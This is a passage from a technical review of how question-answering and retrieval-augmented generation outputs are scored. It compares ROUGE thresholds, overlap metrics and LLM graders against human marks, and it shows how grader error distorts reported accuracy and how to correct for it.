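The paper also concludes that larger models don't do better, because GPT-OSS 20B scored below Mistral 7B on every metric. The scores are too sensitive to length and wording to support that conclusion. Someone using this table to choose an open-weight model could easily reject the better one.

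### Labelling answers with a ROUGE pass mark

Hallucination detectors try to predict, without a reference answer, whether a model has made something up. Many rely on signs that the model was uncertain. Testing a detector requires answers already labelled right or wrong, and some researchers use overlap scores to assign those labels. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 such evaluations, five of which used ROUGE for the labels.

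Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested the effect of changing how answers are labelled. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets without retrieved passages. The researchers first labelled the answers with the usual rule, which counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3 and as a hallucination otherwise. They then had GPT-4o mini label the same answers by comparing them with the references.

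By the length formula, any answer longer than five words fails this rule if the reference is one word long, and any answer longer than 11 words fails if the reference is two words long. In one of the paper's examples, a 12-word sentence that gives the right year for *Pride and Prejudice* counts as a hallucination because the reference is only "1813". In another, the wrong answer "23 episodes" passes against the reference "24 episodes".

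The two labels give very different accuracy figures for the same answers. The researchers ran each model once with only an instruction to be brief, and once with five sample questions and short answers in the prompt. These are the shares of answers labelled correct on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Dataset | Model | Examples in prompt | ROUGE rule | GPT-4o mini |
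|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama | No | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Natural Questions | Llama | Yes | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | No | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | Yes | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | No | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | Yes | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | No | 29.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | Yes | 53.8% | 69.7% |

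On Natural Questions, the examples raised Mistral's accuracy under the ROUGE rule from 7.8% to 20.9% by bringing its answers closer in form to the references, while its graded accuracy fell slightly. On TriviaQA without examples, Llama beat Mistral by 30 points under the ROUGE rule and by 6 points when GPT-4o mini graded the answers. With examples, the two models were level in graded accuracy.

### How the labels change the best detector

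The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table shows five methods on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, generated without examples in the prompt.

| Method | What it uses | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
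| Answer length | The number of tokens | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | Patterns in the model's internal activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Consistency of activations over several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies over several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length alone beats every detector, because the ROUGE rule marks nearly every long answer as wrong. Semantic entropy ranks last of the five with ROUGE labels and first with GPT-4o mini's labels. Eigenscore's warnings correlated with answer length at 0.89 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama, so much of its apparent success may also have come from length.

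The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* gives the largest drop as 45.9%, which is the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the lower figure. The drop is 31% of the original figure. The drops were much smaller for Llama, and on TriviaQA perplexity had a higher AUROC with the new labels than with the old ones (0.789 against 0.733).

Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length is still a modest clue to whether an answer is wrong. With GPT-4o mini's labels and examples in the prompt, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, while the best detectors reached 0.78 and 0.73. A detector that responds to length is somewhat useful, but a developer could get most of its benefit by counting tokens.

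Ielanskyi and colleagues explain why this kind of error does more damage than random mistakes in the labels. If each label has a probability p of being wrong, regardless of the answer, a detector's AUROC changes from A to about A × (1 − 2p) + p. With 10% of labels wrong, detectors at 0.80 and 0.70 drop to 0.74 and 0.66, but their order stays the same. If the mistakes fall mainly on long answers, detectors that respond to length gain an advantage, and the order can change.

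For each detection method, they also picked the labelling rule under which it scored best. Perplexity then ranked among the top three methods in 44% of their tests, compared with 12.5% when they averaged over several LLM graders. Answer length, used as a detection method, ranked in the top three in 56% of tests, up from 31%.

### Which labels people agree with

To check the labels, Janiak and colleagues had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. People judged only 40% of the answers that the ROUGE rule labelled as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini labelled as hallucinations. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The researchers chose the sample to focus on answers where the two labels conflicted, so these figures exaggerate how often either label is wrong on ordinary answers. They are better evidence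 about which label to trust when the two disagree.

ROUGE-L did much better without the fixed pass mark. The researchers compared the raw scores of five metrics with GPT-4o mini's labels. ROUGE-L had the highest AUROC, 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, against 0.62 and 0.68 for BLEU. This means that a right answer from Llama had a higher ROUGE-L score than a wrong one about 88% of the time, even though many right answers scored below 0.3. A lower pass mark would have accepted more of them, but the best value depends on how long a model's answers are, so it would have to change whenever the model or the prompt did.

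Researchers have not settled on one way to label answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) set the ROUGE-L pass mark at 0.5, which penalises long answers even more. *DRIFT* (2026) rejected string matching as unreliable and used GPT-4o to label the answers. Detectors with the same AUROC in these papers may therefore differ greatly in how well they find wrong answers.

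## Comparisons of open-weight models scored by several measures at once

Someone choosing between open-weight generators usually has a benchmark table and no human grades. If every measure ranks the models in the same order, it makes little difference which measure they use. FiD and Llama 2 ranked in opposite orders on exact match and token recall, but FiD had learned to answer in a few words. Newer comparisons test models that all write in full sentences. They also give some idea of whether retrieval's apparent benefit depends on the measure.

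### BERGEN and its open-weight grader

In 2024 NAVER LABS Europe released BERGEN, a software library for running RAG systems on many question sets under the same settings. Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) used it in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* to test open-weight models on 13 question sets, and they describe three of its measures. Match checks whether the response contains the whole reference answer, Recall is token recall, and LLMEval uses an open-weight model to grade the response as right or wrong.

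BERGEN found that LLMEval, which uses an open-weight grader, correlated better with GPT-4's verdicts than the string-matching scores did. This was useful to anyone who couldn't send answers to a hosted model, but GPT-4 accepted 13% of the wrong answers in the study by Adlakha and colleagues. If the open-weight grader accepts the same wrong answers as GPT-4, those shared errors will raise the correlation.

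Misrahi and colleagues relied mostly on LLMEval because many of their reference answers are long. One reference answer, to a cooking question, is a 20-word sentence explaining the difference between a clove and a head of garlic. A model would have to reproduce the whole sentence to score on Match. Recall can be too lenient. Eleven of the 20 words are "a", "is", "as", "of", "and", "the" and "to", so an unrelated paragraph could score 55% unless the program removes common words first.

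### Three small models and four measures

*Ext2Gen* (Song, Choi and Kim, 2025) scores the same answers in four ways. It uses 1,000 questions, 200 each from Wikipedia, web search, medical papers, news and government reports. Each prompt contains the passage with the answer and up to 25 irrelevant passages, in random order. The model first copies out the sentences it selects as relevant and then writes an answer, and only the answer is scored.

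Inclusion accuracy is the same as Match. For the graded score, GPT-4o decides whether the response includes the true answer. The other two measures are the F1 versions of ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The researchers also gave the models the relevant passages alone, to see how well they could do without distractions. The table shows both conditions for models with no extra training.

| Model | Passages | Inclusion accuracy | GPT-4o grader | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
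|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixed | 0.341 | 0.733 | 0.212 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mixed | 0.286 | 0.595 | 0.162 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Mixed | 0.258 | 0.516 | 0.141 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Relevant only | 0.439 | 0.918 | 0.339 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Relevant only | 0.446 | 0.877 | 0.310 | 0.876 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Relevant only | 0.417 | 0.877 | 0.271 | 0.871 |

With mixed passages, all four measures rank Llama 8B first, Llama 3B second and Qwen 3B third. Irrelevant passages lower every model's score on all four measures. If the grader is right, ROUGE-L alone would have been enough to choose the best model.

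The three models were easy to rank here because the grader's scores for them span 22 points. When the models are given only the relevant passages, their scores are closer and the measures no longer agree. Llama 3B scores slightly higher than Llama 8B on inclusion accuracy but lower on the other three measures. The grader gives Llama 3B and Qwen 3B the same score, but Llama 3B leads by 0.039 on ROUGE-L. That gap is larger than the one between Llama 3B and Llama 8B.

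The two measures differ even more in the scores they give than in how they rank the models. With mixed passages, Llama 8B gets 34% on inclusion accuracy and 73% from the GPT-4o grader, so GPT-4o marked at least 39% of its answers correct even though they did not contain the reference text. Many of the questions ask for an explanation or a set of steps, which a model is unlikely to word exactly as the reference does.

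### One model trained in two ways

The clearest disagreement between the measures comes from two versions of the same model. Song and colleagues collected answers from eight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, and scored each answer on all four measures. They then paired better and worse answers to the same question and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the better one in each pair.

For R1, the better answer in each training pair is the one with the higher combined score on inclusion accuracy and the GPT-4o grade. R2 uses the same rule but adds pairs that tie on those measures, in which the better answer is the one whose ROUGE-L and BERTScore sum is at least 0.30 higher. The added pairs teach R2 to write more like the reference.

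| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average words per answer | Inclusion accuracy | GPT-4o grader | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46 | 0.341 | 0.733 | 0.212 | 0.859 |
| R1 | 59 | 0.481 | 0.889 | 0.212 | 0.860 |
| R2 | 43 | 0.463 | 0.860 | 0.370 | 0.885 |

R1's training raised its graded score by almost 16 points but left ROUGE-L unchanged, so a developer who checked only ROUGE-L would have concluded that the training had failed. R1 also scores higher than R2 on inclusion accuracy and with the grader, but its ROUGE-L score is little more than half of R2's. In the versions that the researchers trained from Llama 3.2 3B, R1 again scores higher than R2 with the grader (0.773 to 0.750) and lower on ROUGE-L (0.179 to 0.228).

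Length explains some of this. By the formula F1 = 2k/(r + n), if a 59-word answer and a 43-word answer match the same number of words in the reference, the longer one scores at least 73% as much as the shorter, however long the reference is. R1's ROUGE-L is only 57% of R2's, which suggests that R2's wording is also closer to the references, as the researchers trained it to be. This calculation is rough because it treats every answer as if it had the average length.

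For the same reason, R2's scores on ROUGE-L and BERTScore are weak evidence that its answers are better. R1 has a similar advantage on the other two measures, which were used to train it. The sentences each version copied out before answering are a more independent clue. R1 copied at least one sentence from 91% of the relevant passages, R2 from 81% and the untrained model from 76%. However, R1 also copied more sentences per question (5.1 against 3.3), which made it more likely to include one from a relevant passage, and a larger share of its copied sentences came from irrelevant passages.

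Song and colleagues average the four measures, and R2 wins by 0.644 to 0.610. They call R2 on par with the untrained model given only relevant passages, because that model also averages 0.644. But the untrained model's graded score is 0.918, about 6 points higher than R2's and 3 points higher than R1's. R2 makes up the difference on the other three measures, about half of it on ROUGE-L. An average that rewards shorter answers in the expected wording shouldn't count as an accuracy figure, though such answers may well be better for users.

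ROUGE-L also barely changed when the researchers removed the step of copying out sentences from the prompt. The untrained model's graded score fell from 0.733 to 0.602, while its ROUGE-L went from 0.212 to 0.206. In a later test on 600 questions, with the models connected to real search engines over millions of passages, ROUGE-L and BERTScore again varied less than the other measures.

Inclusion accuracy can also score an answer too high. The researchers give the example of a question about how many people died at the Chelmno extermination camp. R1's answer contains the reference figure, so it gets full marks for inclusion. GPT-4o gave it 0, which the researchers attribute to the amount of irrelevant information in the answer.

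### Does retrieval help with medical questions?

In these tests the researchers supplied the relevant passage. The choice of measure can also affect whether adding a retriever appears to improve the answers. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) compared five open-weight models with and without retrieval. They tried four retrieval methods on each of four collections: abstracts from the medical database PubMed, medical textbooks, posts from Yahoo Answers, and doctors' replies from the website HealthCareMagic. The retriever supplied five documents per question.

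Seven of the ten question sets are open-ended, and the researchers scored them with ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore. The other three are multiple-choice exams, so a program can count the correct answers. The table gives each group's average on a scale of 0 to 100. The ranges cover the four collections, with scores averaged over the four retrieval methods.

| Model | ROUGE-L, no retrieval | ROUGE-L, with retrieval | Exam accuracy, no retrieval | Exam accuracy, with retrieval |
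|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.22 | 14.14 to 14.66 | 86.4 | 82.3 to 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.56 | 13.72 to 13.91 | 85.6 | 84.0 to 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.91 | 13.00 to 13.56 | 83.3 | 79.7 to 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.06 | 12.81 to 14.24 | 82.8 | 77.3 to 80.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.64 | 13.80 to 14.44 | 75.7 | 68.6 to 72.3 |

Retrieval lowered the exam accuracy of four of the five models whichever of the four collections the retriever searched, although it looks slightly useful on ROUGE-L. Mistral's ROUGE-L score rose with every collection, but its exam accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points each time.

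The order of the models also depends on the measure. Without retrieval, Mistral is second on ROUGE-L, first on BERTScore and last on the exams, 7 points behind the next model. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and exam scores is 0.3. Nourbakhsh and colleagues write that Mistral lags behind the other small models whatever the retrieval set-up, and that the two 70B-scale models are consistently stronger than the small ones. Both claims are true of the exams but not of ROUGE-L, on which Mistral scores highest of all five models when given passages from Yahoo Answers.

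They also conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of retrieval. The exam results give this some support, since the models differ by up to 10.7 points and the largest effect of retrieval is a loss of 7.1 points. But on ROUGE-L the five models differ by only 1.3 points without retrieval, about the same as the 1.2 points Llama 8B gained from the PubMed collection.

The two columns of scores come from different questions, which weakens any comparison between them. A model might write good advice for patients and still do badly on an exam for doctors. Exams may also understate how much retrieval helps, because models have probably seen much of the material in training. Since nobody graded the open answers for correctness, the study can't show whether Mistral's ROUGE-L ranking reflects its knowledge or its style.

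### Where the ROUGE gain came from

Llama 8B made the largest average gain from retrieval, rising from 13.06 to 14.24 with PubMed abstracts. About 70% of that gain came from one question set, BioASQ, where its score rose from 21.65 to 27.43. BioASQ has 80 of the 5,080 test questions, but the average weights all seven sets equally. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about 0.4 points instead of 1.2.

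BioASQ is also the set whose reference answers experts wrote from PubMed abstracts. A model given such abstracts can score higher because it has found the right facts, because it repeats the abstracts' wording, or both. ROUGE can't separate these causes, but a grader could. Misrahi and colleagues used a grader on other BioASQ questions, which ask for a fact, a list or a yes or no, and found that PubMed passages raised Llama 3 8B's score from 64% to 76%. So the gain on BioASQ is probably real, though its size in ROUGE points is not very informative.

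Another of the seven sets, MeQSum, may not measure answer accuracy. It consists of health questions from the public and medical experts' summaries of those questions. If the summaries served as the references, the program compared each model's answer with a shorter version of the question. This would explain why all five models scored lowest on this set, between 5 and 7, with or without retrieval.

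An average of 13 or 14 is low enough that chance matches become a concern. In *RECOM*, answers paired with the wrong questions still scored 12.27 on ROUGE-L. That figure does not carry over to medical questions, but a further experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggests a similar problem. When they increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from one to ten, Llama 8B's exam accuracy fell from 83% to 10%. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so most of its replies probably did not follow the task. Yet its ROUGE-L on the open questions fell only from 14.29 to 8.38, which is still nearly 60% of the original score.

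Changing the number of retrieved documents produced the same contrast. ROUGE-L moved by less than 0.2 points for every model between 5 and 50 documents, while Mistral's exam accuracy fell steadily after 3 documents, to 51% at 25. A developer relying only on ROUGE-L would not see that adding documents lowered Mistral's accuracy.

### What happens when the passages contain the answer

Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the small gains to the models' limited ability to use the evidence. ROUGE scores are poor support for this, because a model that found the answer but reworded it could score the same as one that ignored the documents. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't directly measure how far models use evidence, but they ran a more direct test on PubMedQA, whose questions are answered yes, no or maybe. They kept 100 questions for which a language model judged that every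 retrieval method had found enough information.

With passages from BM25, a standard keyword search method, Llama 70B's score rose from 41% without documents to 66%, and Llama 8B's rose from 41% to 58%. Mistral gained 5 points and both Qwen models lost 3. Each figure comes from 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so only the Llama gains are clear. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, every model did worse than with no documents, and Llama 70B dropped to 26%.

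Retrieval therefore had large effects, both positive and negative, on questions with fixed answers, and the paper's title is too broad. It is unknown whether the overlap scores hid similar effects on the open questions.

### Graded accuracy with and without retrieval

Misrahi and colleagues measured the benefit of retrieval with the LLM grader instead. Their system uses one model to find candidate passages and a second, called a reranker, to reorder them by comparing each with the question. These are some of the results for two Llama models, as shares of answers that the grader marked correct:

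| Question set | Llama 3.2 1B, no retrieval | Llama 3.2 1B, with retrieval | Llama 3 8B, no retrieval | Llama 3 8B, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| SearchQA (trivia) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| ParaphraseRC (film plots) | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Science (long answers) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| FiQA (finance, long answers) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
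| SyllabusQA (university courses) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Retrieval raised the 8B model's graded accuracy on 10 of the 12 sets in this comparison, often by more than 10 points. These results are much more favourable to retrieval than those of the biomedical study, but the two studies used different questions, retrievers and measures. Even when the researchers supplied the documents known to contain the answer, accuracy was still 20 to 30 points below 100%.

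SyllabusQA scores fell by 7 and 14 points with retrieval, although this set should be one of those that benefit most, because nobody can know a particular course's rules without its syllabus. One likely reason is that some reference answers say there isn't enough information. A model without documents can get those right by saying it doesn't know, whereas one given a similar course's syllabus may answer with that course's rules. Part of the no-retrieval score would then come from refusals.

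The science row is also odd because, without retrieval, the grader marked 49% of the 1B model's answers correct and only 33% of the 8B model's. The larger model is unlikely to know that much less science, so something else about its answers may have led the grader to reject them. Reading a sample of the rejected answers would probably settle this, but an overlap score wouldn't, because the science references are long and Recall is hard to interpret for them.

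The researchers also trained three models on 450,000 questions with short reference answers and five retrieved documents each. Mistral 7B's graded accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.85 on the trivia set and fell from 0.65 to 0.53 on the sets with long answers. Llama 3 8B went from 0.75 to 0.82 and from 0.61 to 0.49. A developer who tested such a model only on short factual questions would miss the loss. Overlap metrics such as F1 and exact match would probably make that mistake more likely, since a model trained to answer briefly scores higher on them from brevity alone.

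### A single grader can still give several rankings

Dropping the overlap metrics doesn't produce a single ranking of models either. Itai and colleagues used only an LLM grader to score answers on *LIT-RAGBench*. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had the highest overall score of the open-weight models, 0.859, just behind GPT-5's 0.872.

The formula in the paper averages the scores of the five question categories, but the published overall figures match a pooled count of entries from all categories. A question that tests two skills counts in both categories, which gives 156 entries. The scores correspond to 136 correct entries for GPT-5 and 134 for Qwen. Averaging the five categories on the Japanese questions, as in the formula, gives Qwen 0.865 and GPT-5 0.862, and puts two other OpenAI models, o4-mini (0.877) and o3 (0.869), ahead of both. GPT-5 is first or fourth in Japanese depending on the averaging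 method, so Qwen and GPT-5 are best treated as about equal on this test in Japanese. In English, GPT-5 is ahead of Qwen by either method.

Translation also changed the order of two open-weight models. On the 54 questions that the passages answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Gemma 3 27B in Japanese (0.660 to 0.517) but lower in English (0.618 to 0.680). With so few questions, some of this may be noise, but it is still a reason to test a generator in the language its users will write in, whichever measure is available.

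### Two rankings and no human marks

An LLM grader can recognise a paraphrase, but it isn't necessarily right when it disagrees with another measure about two models. Suppose the R1 and R2 versions of Llama 8B both answer 84 of every 100 questions correctly, and GPT-4o marks all of those answers as correct. If it also marks 2 of R2's 16 wrong answers and 5 of R1's as correct, it will report 86% and 89%, which are almost exactly the published figures. It might plausibly accept more wrong answers from R1, because R1 writes longer answers and the grader is instructed to check whether the true answer is included. The published scores are also consistent with R1 being better by more than 3 points, which could be the case if the grader wrongly rejects more of R1's answers than R2's.

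Counting the measures on which each model scores well doesn't help much in comparing models. In the biomedical study, Mistral ranks in the top two of five models on ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore, third on ROUGE-1, and last only on the exams. The first four measures all compare the wording or embeddings of an answer with those of a reference, so a feature of style that raises one score will often raise the others, and their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

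## Studies that check LLM graders against people

To find out whether a grader accepts too many wrong answers or rejects too many right ones, people have to mark the same answers. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues at NVIDIA compared 54 graders with human marks on 1,994 answers.

### Fifty-four graders and three people

Four open-weight models wrote the answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron 70B, which NVIDIA built from Llama 3.1. The questions came from six sources, including SQuAD, HotpotQA, technical questions and a collection of 5,000 corporate documents. The models wrote some answers with no documents in the prompt, some with two retrieved passages and some with the reference passages, so not all of the answers came from RAG in the strict sense.

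Three people with relevant expertise marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of them was 0.801. The LLM graders marked the same answers using the Answer Accuracy prompts from Ragas, and then had to pass two tests.

1. The grader's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark. Of the 54 graders, 36 passed.
2. The grader's average kappa with the three people must be close to the people's kappas with one another, or higher. The researchers express the gap as a z-score, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the human kappas. Of the 36 graders, 23 were within one standard deviation, which the paper calls "human-like". Another four were more than one standard deviation above, which it calls "super-consistent". The remaining nine failed.

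| Grader | Open-weight? | Correlation | Kappa | z-score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 0.880 | 0.811 | 1.43 | Both tests |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0.879 | 0.812 | 1.34 | Both tests |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Both tests |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | 0.858 | 0.785 | 0.14 | Both tests |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Correlation only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 | Correlation only |
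| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.670 | 0.532 | −7.74 | Neither |

Twenty-two of the 43 open-weight graders and 5 of the 11 closed ones passed both tests. An organisation that has to keep its answers in-house therefore lost little grading quality by using an open-weight model, at least among models of that generation. Very small graders did worse. The smallest open-weight model to pass had 12 billion parameters, although Qwen3 4B came close.

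The count of 27 passing graders depends heavily on the cut-off. With the conventional limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 graders would pass, including GPT-4o, and with a limit of 0.5 only 18 would. The z-scores also don't follow from the formula in the paper. Qwen2.5 72B has a positive z-score although its kappa is below the human 0.801, and Llama 3.1 8B has a slightly higher kappa than GPT-4o but a much lower z-score. The kappas are safer to rely on than the labels.

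### High correlation, poor agreement

Han and colleagues added the second test because correlation ignores whether a grader's marks are too high or too low overall. They describe a hypothetical grader that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

For example, suppose people give 40 answers a 1, 30 answers a 0.5 and 30 answers a 0. A strict grader marks everything one step lower, so the 40 best answers get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Its correlation with people is 0.88, as high as that of the best grader in the study. But it agrees with people only on the 30 answers that both mark 0. Two raters with these totals would be expected to agree on 30 answers by chance, so kappa is 0. The grader's average score is 0.20, while people's is 0.55.

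None of the 54 real graders was like this. Every grader with a correlation of at least 0.80 had a kappa of at least 0.709, and the two measures ranked the graders almost identically. The second test mattered mainly for graders near the pass mark, such as GPT-4o. It would matter more with a rubric that makes the grader much stricter than the human markers.

### Graders that mark their own family

All four models that wrote answers also served as graders, and several other graders belong to the Llama or Mistral families. Mixtral 8x22B, the grader with the highest kappa (0.813), wrote some of the answers it marked. If models favour answers like their own, the ranking of graders might be misleading.

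Favouring answers from its own model family would probably lower a grader's kappa, however, because the human markers don't share that preference. Gemma 3 27B did as well as Mixtral although no Gemma model wrote any of the answers, while Nemotron 70B (0.756) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.730) did much worse even though the set included some of their own answers. Such favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking.

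The paper doesn't break down its results by the model that wrote the answers, so it doesn't show whether a grader favors some models' answers, which matters when choosing a generator. A Llama grader could have an overall kappa of 0.80 and still accept more of Llama's wrong answers than of Mixtral's.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested whether three closed models, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, favoured their own answers when grading. They changed one fact in the passages for each question, for example a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Each model wrote an answer from the altered passages, and all three then checked every answer against the original passages. The researchers compared graders on the same answer, so differences in writing quality could not affect the result. When an answer contained the planted error, the model that had written it flagged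 the error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two did, a difference well within the margin of error.

When an answer avoided the planted error, the model that wrote it flagged it 4.3 points less often than other graders did, a clear difference. Selvam and Ghosh don't regard this as leniency. They reviewed 25 flags on such answers and found no false alarms, only other real errors, labelling mistakes and unclear cases. But if the other graders' extra flags were mostly right, the model was missing some real errors in its own answers. The experiment measured faithfulness to passages, and grading against a reference answer might leave less room for favouritism.

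### Kappa when most answers share one label

Two smaller checks show how much kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to grade answers about videos several hours long, and two people checked its verdicts. The kappa between the grader and the people was 0.61 on a random sample of 600 of the 2,100 answers, and 0.91 on all 300 verdicts from one run over the test set.

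Both people rejected the grader's verdict in only 2.2% of the sample of 600, against 1% in the other check, so the gap between the two results is smaller than it looks. The 300 verdicts were balanced between right and wrong, and individual judgments agreed with the grader 95.8% of the time. Chance agreement with balanced labels is 50%, so kappa is (0.958 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.92. If 94% of the answers had shared one label, chance agreement would have been 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, and 95.8% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.63.

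An uneven mix is therefore a likely reason for the 0.61, though the paper doesn't give the mix for that sample. Raw agreement may also have been lower, since the 2.2% leaves out cases that only one person rejected. Both kappas may be somewhat too high, because the people saw the grader's verdict before giving their own.

The effect is clearer in a test by Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) using *ragR*, a software package for building and evaluating RAG systems. GPT-4o mini answered 90 questions about three documents, including an anatomy textbook and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It then checked whether the retrieved passages supported each of the 383 statements in its answers, and two people did the same without seeing its judgments. GPT-4o mini agreed with the people on 90% to 93% of the statements for each document, but the kappas were 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30. The two people's kappas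 with each other were between 0.60 and 0.75.

Nearly all the statements were supported, so kappa depended on the few that weren't. If people reject 4 of 100 statements and the grader rejects 3 different ones, they agree on 93%, but chance agreement is also about 93%, so kappa is −0.04. Rehman and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of statements that the two raters accept. Here chance agreement is only about 7%, and AC1 is 0.92.

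They conclude from such figures that agreement is very strong, which is too generous if the purpose is to find unsupported statements. The grader in the example missed all four unsupported statements, and a grader that accepted everything would have an even higher AC1, 0.96. Kappa is correctly near zero here, although with so few unsupported statements it is also a very rough estimate. It is more informative to report separately the share of supported statements the grader accepts and the share of unsupported statements it accepts.

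### Lenient and strict graders

In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a student-policy assistant that runs on Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-5.4 graded answers more leniently than people did. It gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from people. The weighted kappa was only 0.14, so GPT-5.4 and the people often disagreed about which answers were good.

The LLM grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a set of legal questions, was too strict. People judged 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while the grader accepted 62.1%. It accepted 85% of the answers that people judged correct and 3% of those they judged wrong. It often rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough.

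A grader's error rates on one kind of answer may not apply to another. In *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach models the contents of a company's documents, the same grading method agreed with people on about 97% of RAG answers but only about 84% of answers that models gave from memory. The researchers think this is because answers from memory were wordier and more confusing, and people also disagreed with one another more about them. When someone compares the two kinds of answer to measure whether retrieval helps, the grader's error rate is therefore different for each kind.

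### What grader error does to a reported accuracy

Let p be the true accuracy of a model, s the share of its right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Then

reported accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × f

In the study by Adlakha and colleagues, GPT-4 marked 89% of correct answers as correct (s = 0.89) and 13% of wrong answers as correct (f = 0.13). At these rates, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would get a measured accuracy of 0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.13, or about 74%.

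Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the reported accuracy is too high when the true accuracy is below f/(1 − s + f) and too low when it is above. For the GPT-4 rates the crossover is at 54%, so this grader overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. It also multiplies the gap between two models by s − f, which is 0.76 here, so a true lead of 4 points appears as about 3.

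### Correcting the figure from a hand-marked sample

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (reported accuracy − f) / (s − f)

For the same example, (0.738 − 0.13)/0.76 gives back 0.80. The method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM graders in the same way. To estimate s and f, a developer has people mark a sample of the model's answers as right or wrong, then calculates the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted.

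The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, since s and f are themselves estimates. If the grader marks 1,000 answers and people mark another 100, finding 80 of them right, the corrected accuracy is 0.80, with a margin of about 0.09 either way by the variance formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues. Using only the 100 answers marked by people gives a margin of 0.08, so in this example the grader's 1,000 verdicts don't make the estimate more precise.

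With a better grader, one that accepts 98% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the margin falls to about 0.04. Getting that margin without a grader would take about 400 hand-marked answers. Developers can also choose which answers people mark. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with ten right and ten wrong answers, then marking more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, prefers a different method, PPI++. It starts from the accuracy that people found in the hand-marked sample and adds λ times the difference between the grader's pass rate on the full set and its pass rate on the sample. Suppose people mark 78% of a 100-answer sample as right, and the grader passes 72% of the sample and 74% of the full set. The sample was probably slightly harder than average, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises by two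 percentage points to 80%. The method sets λ to minimise the estimate's uncertainty. For a poor grader, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the accuracy people found in the sample.

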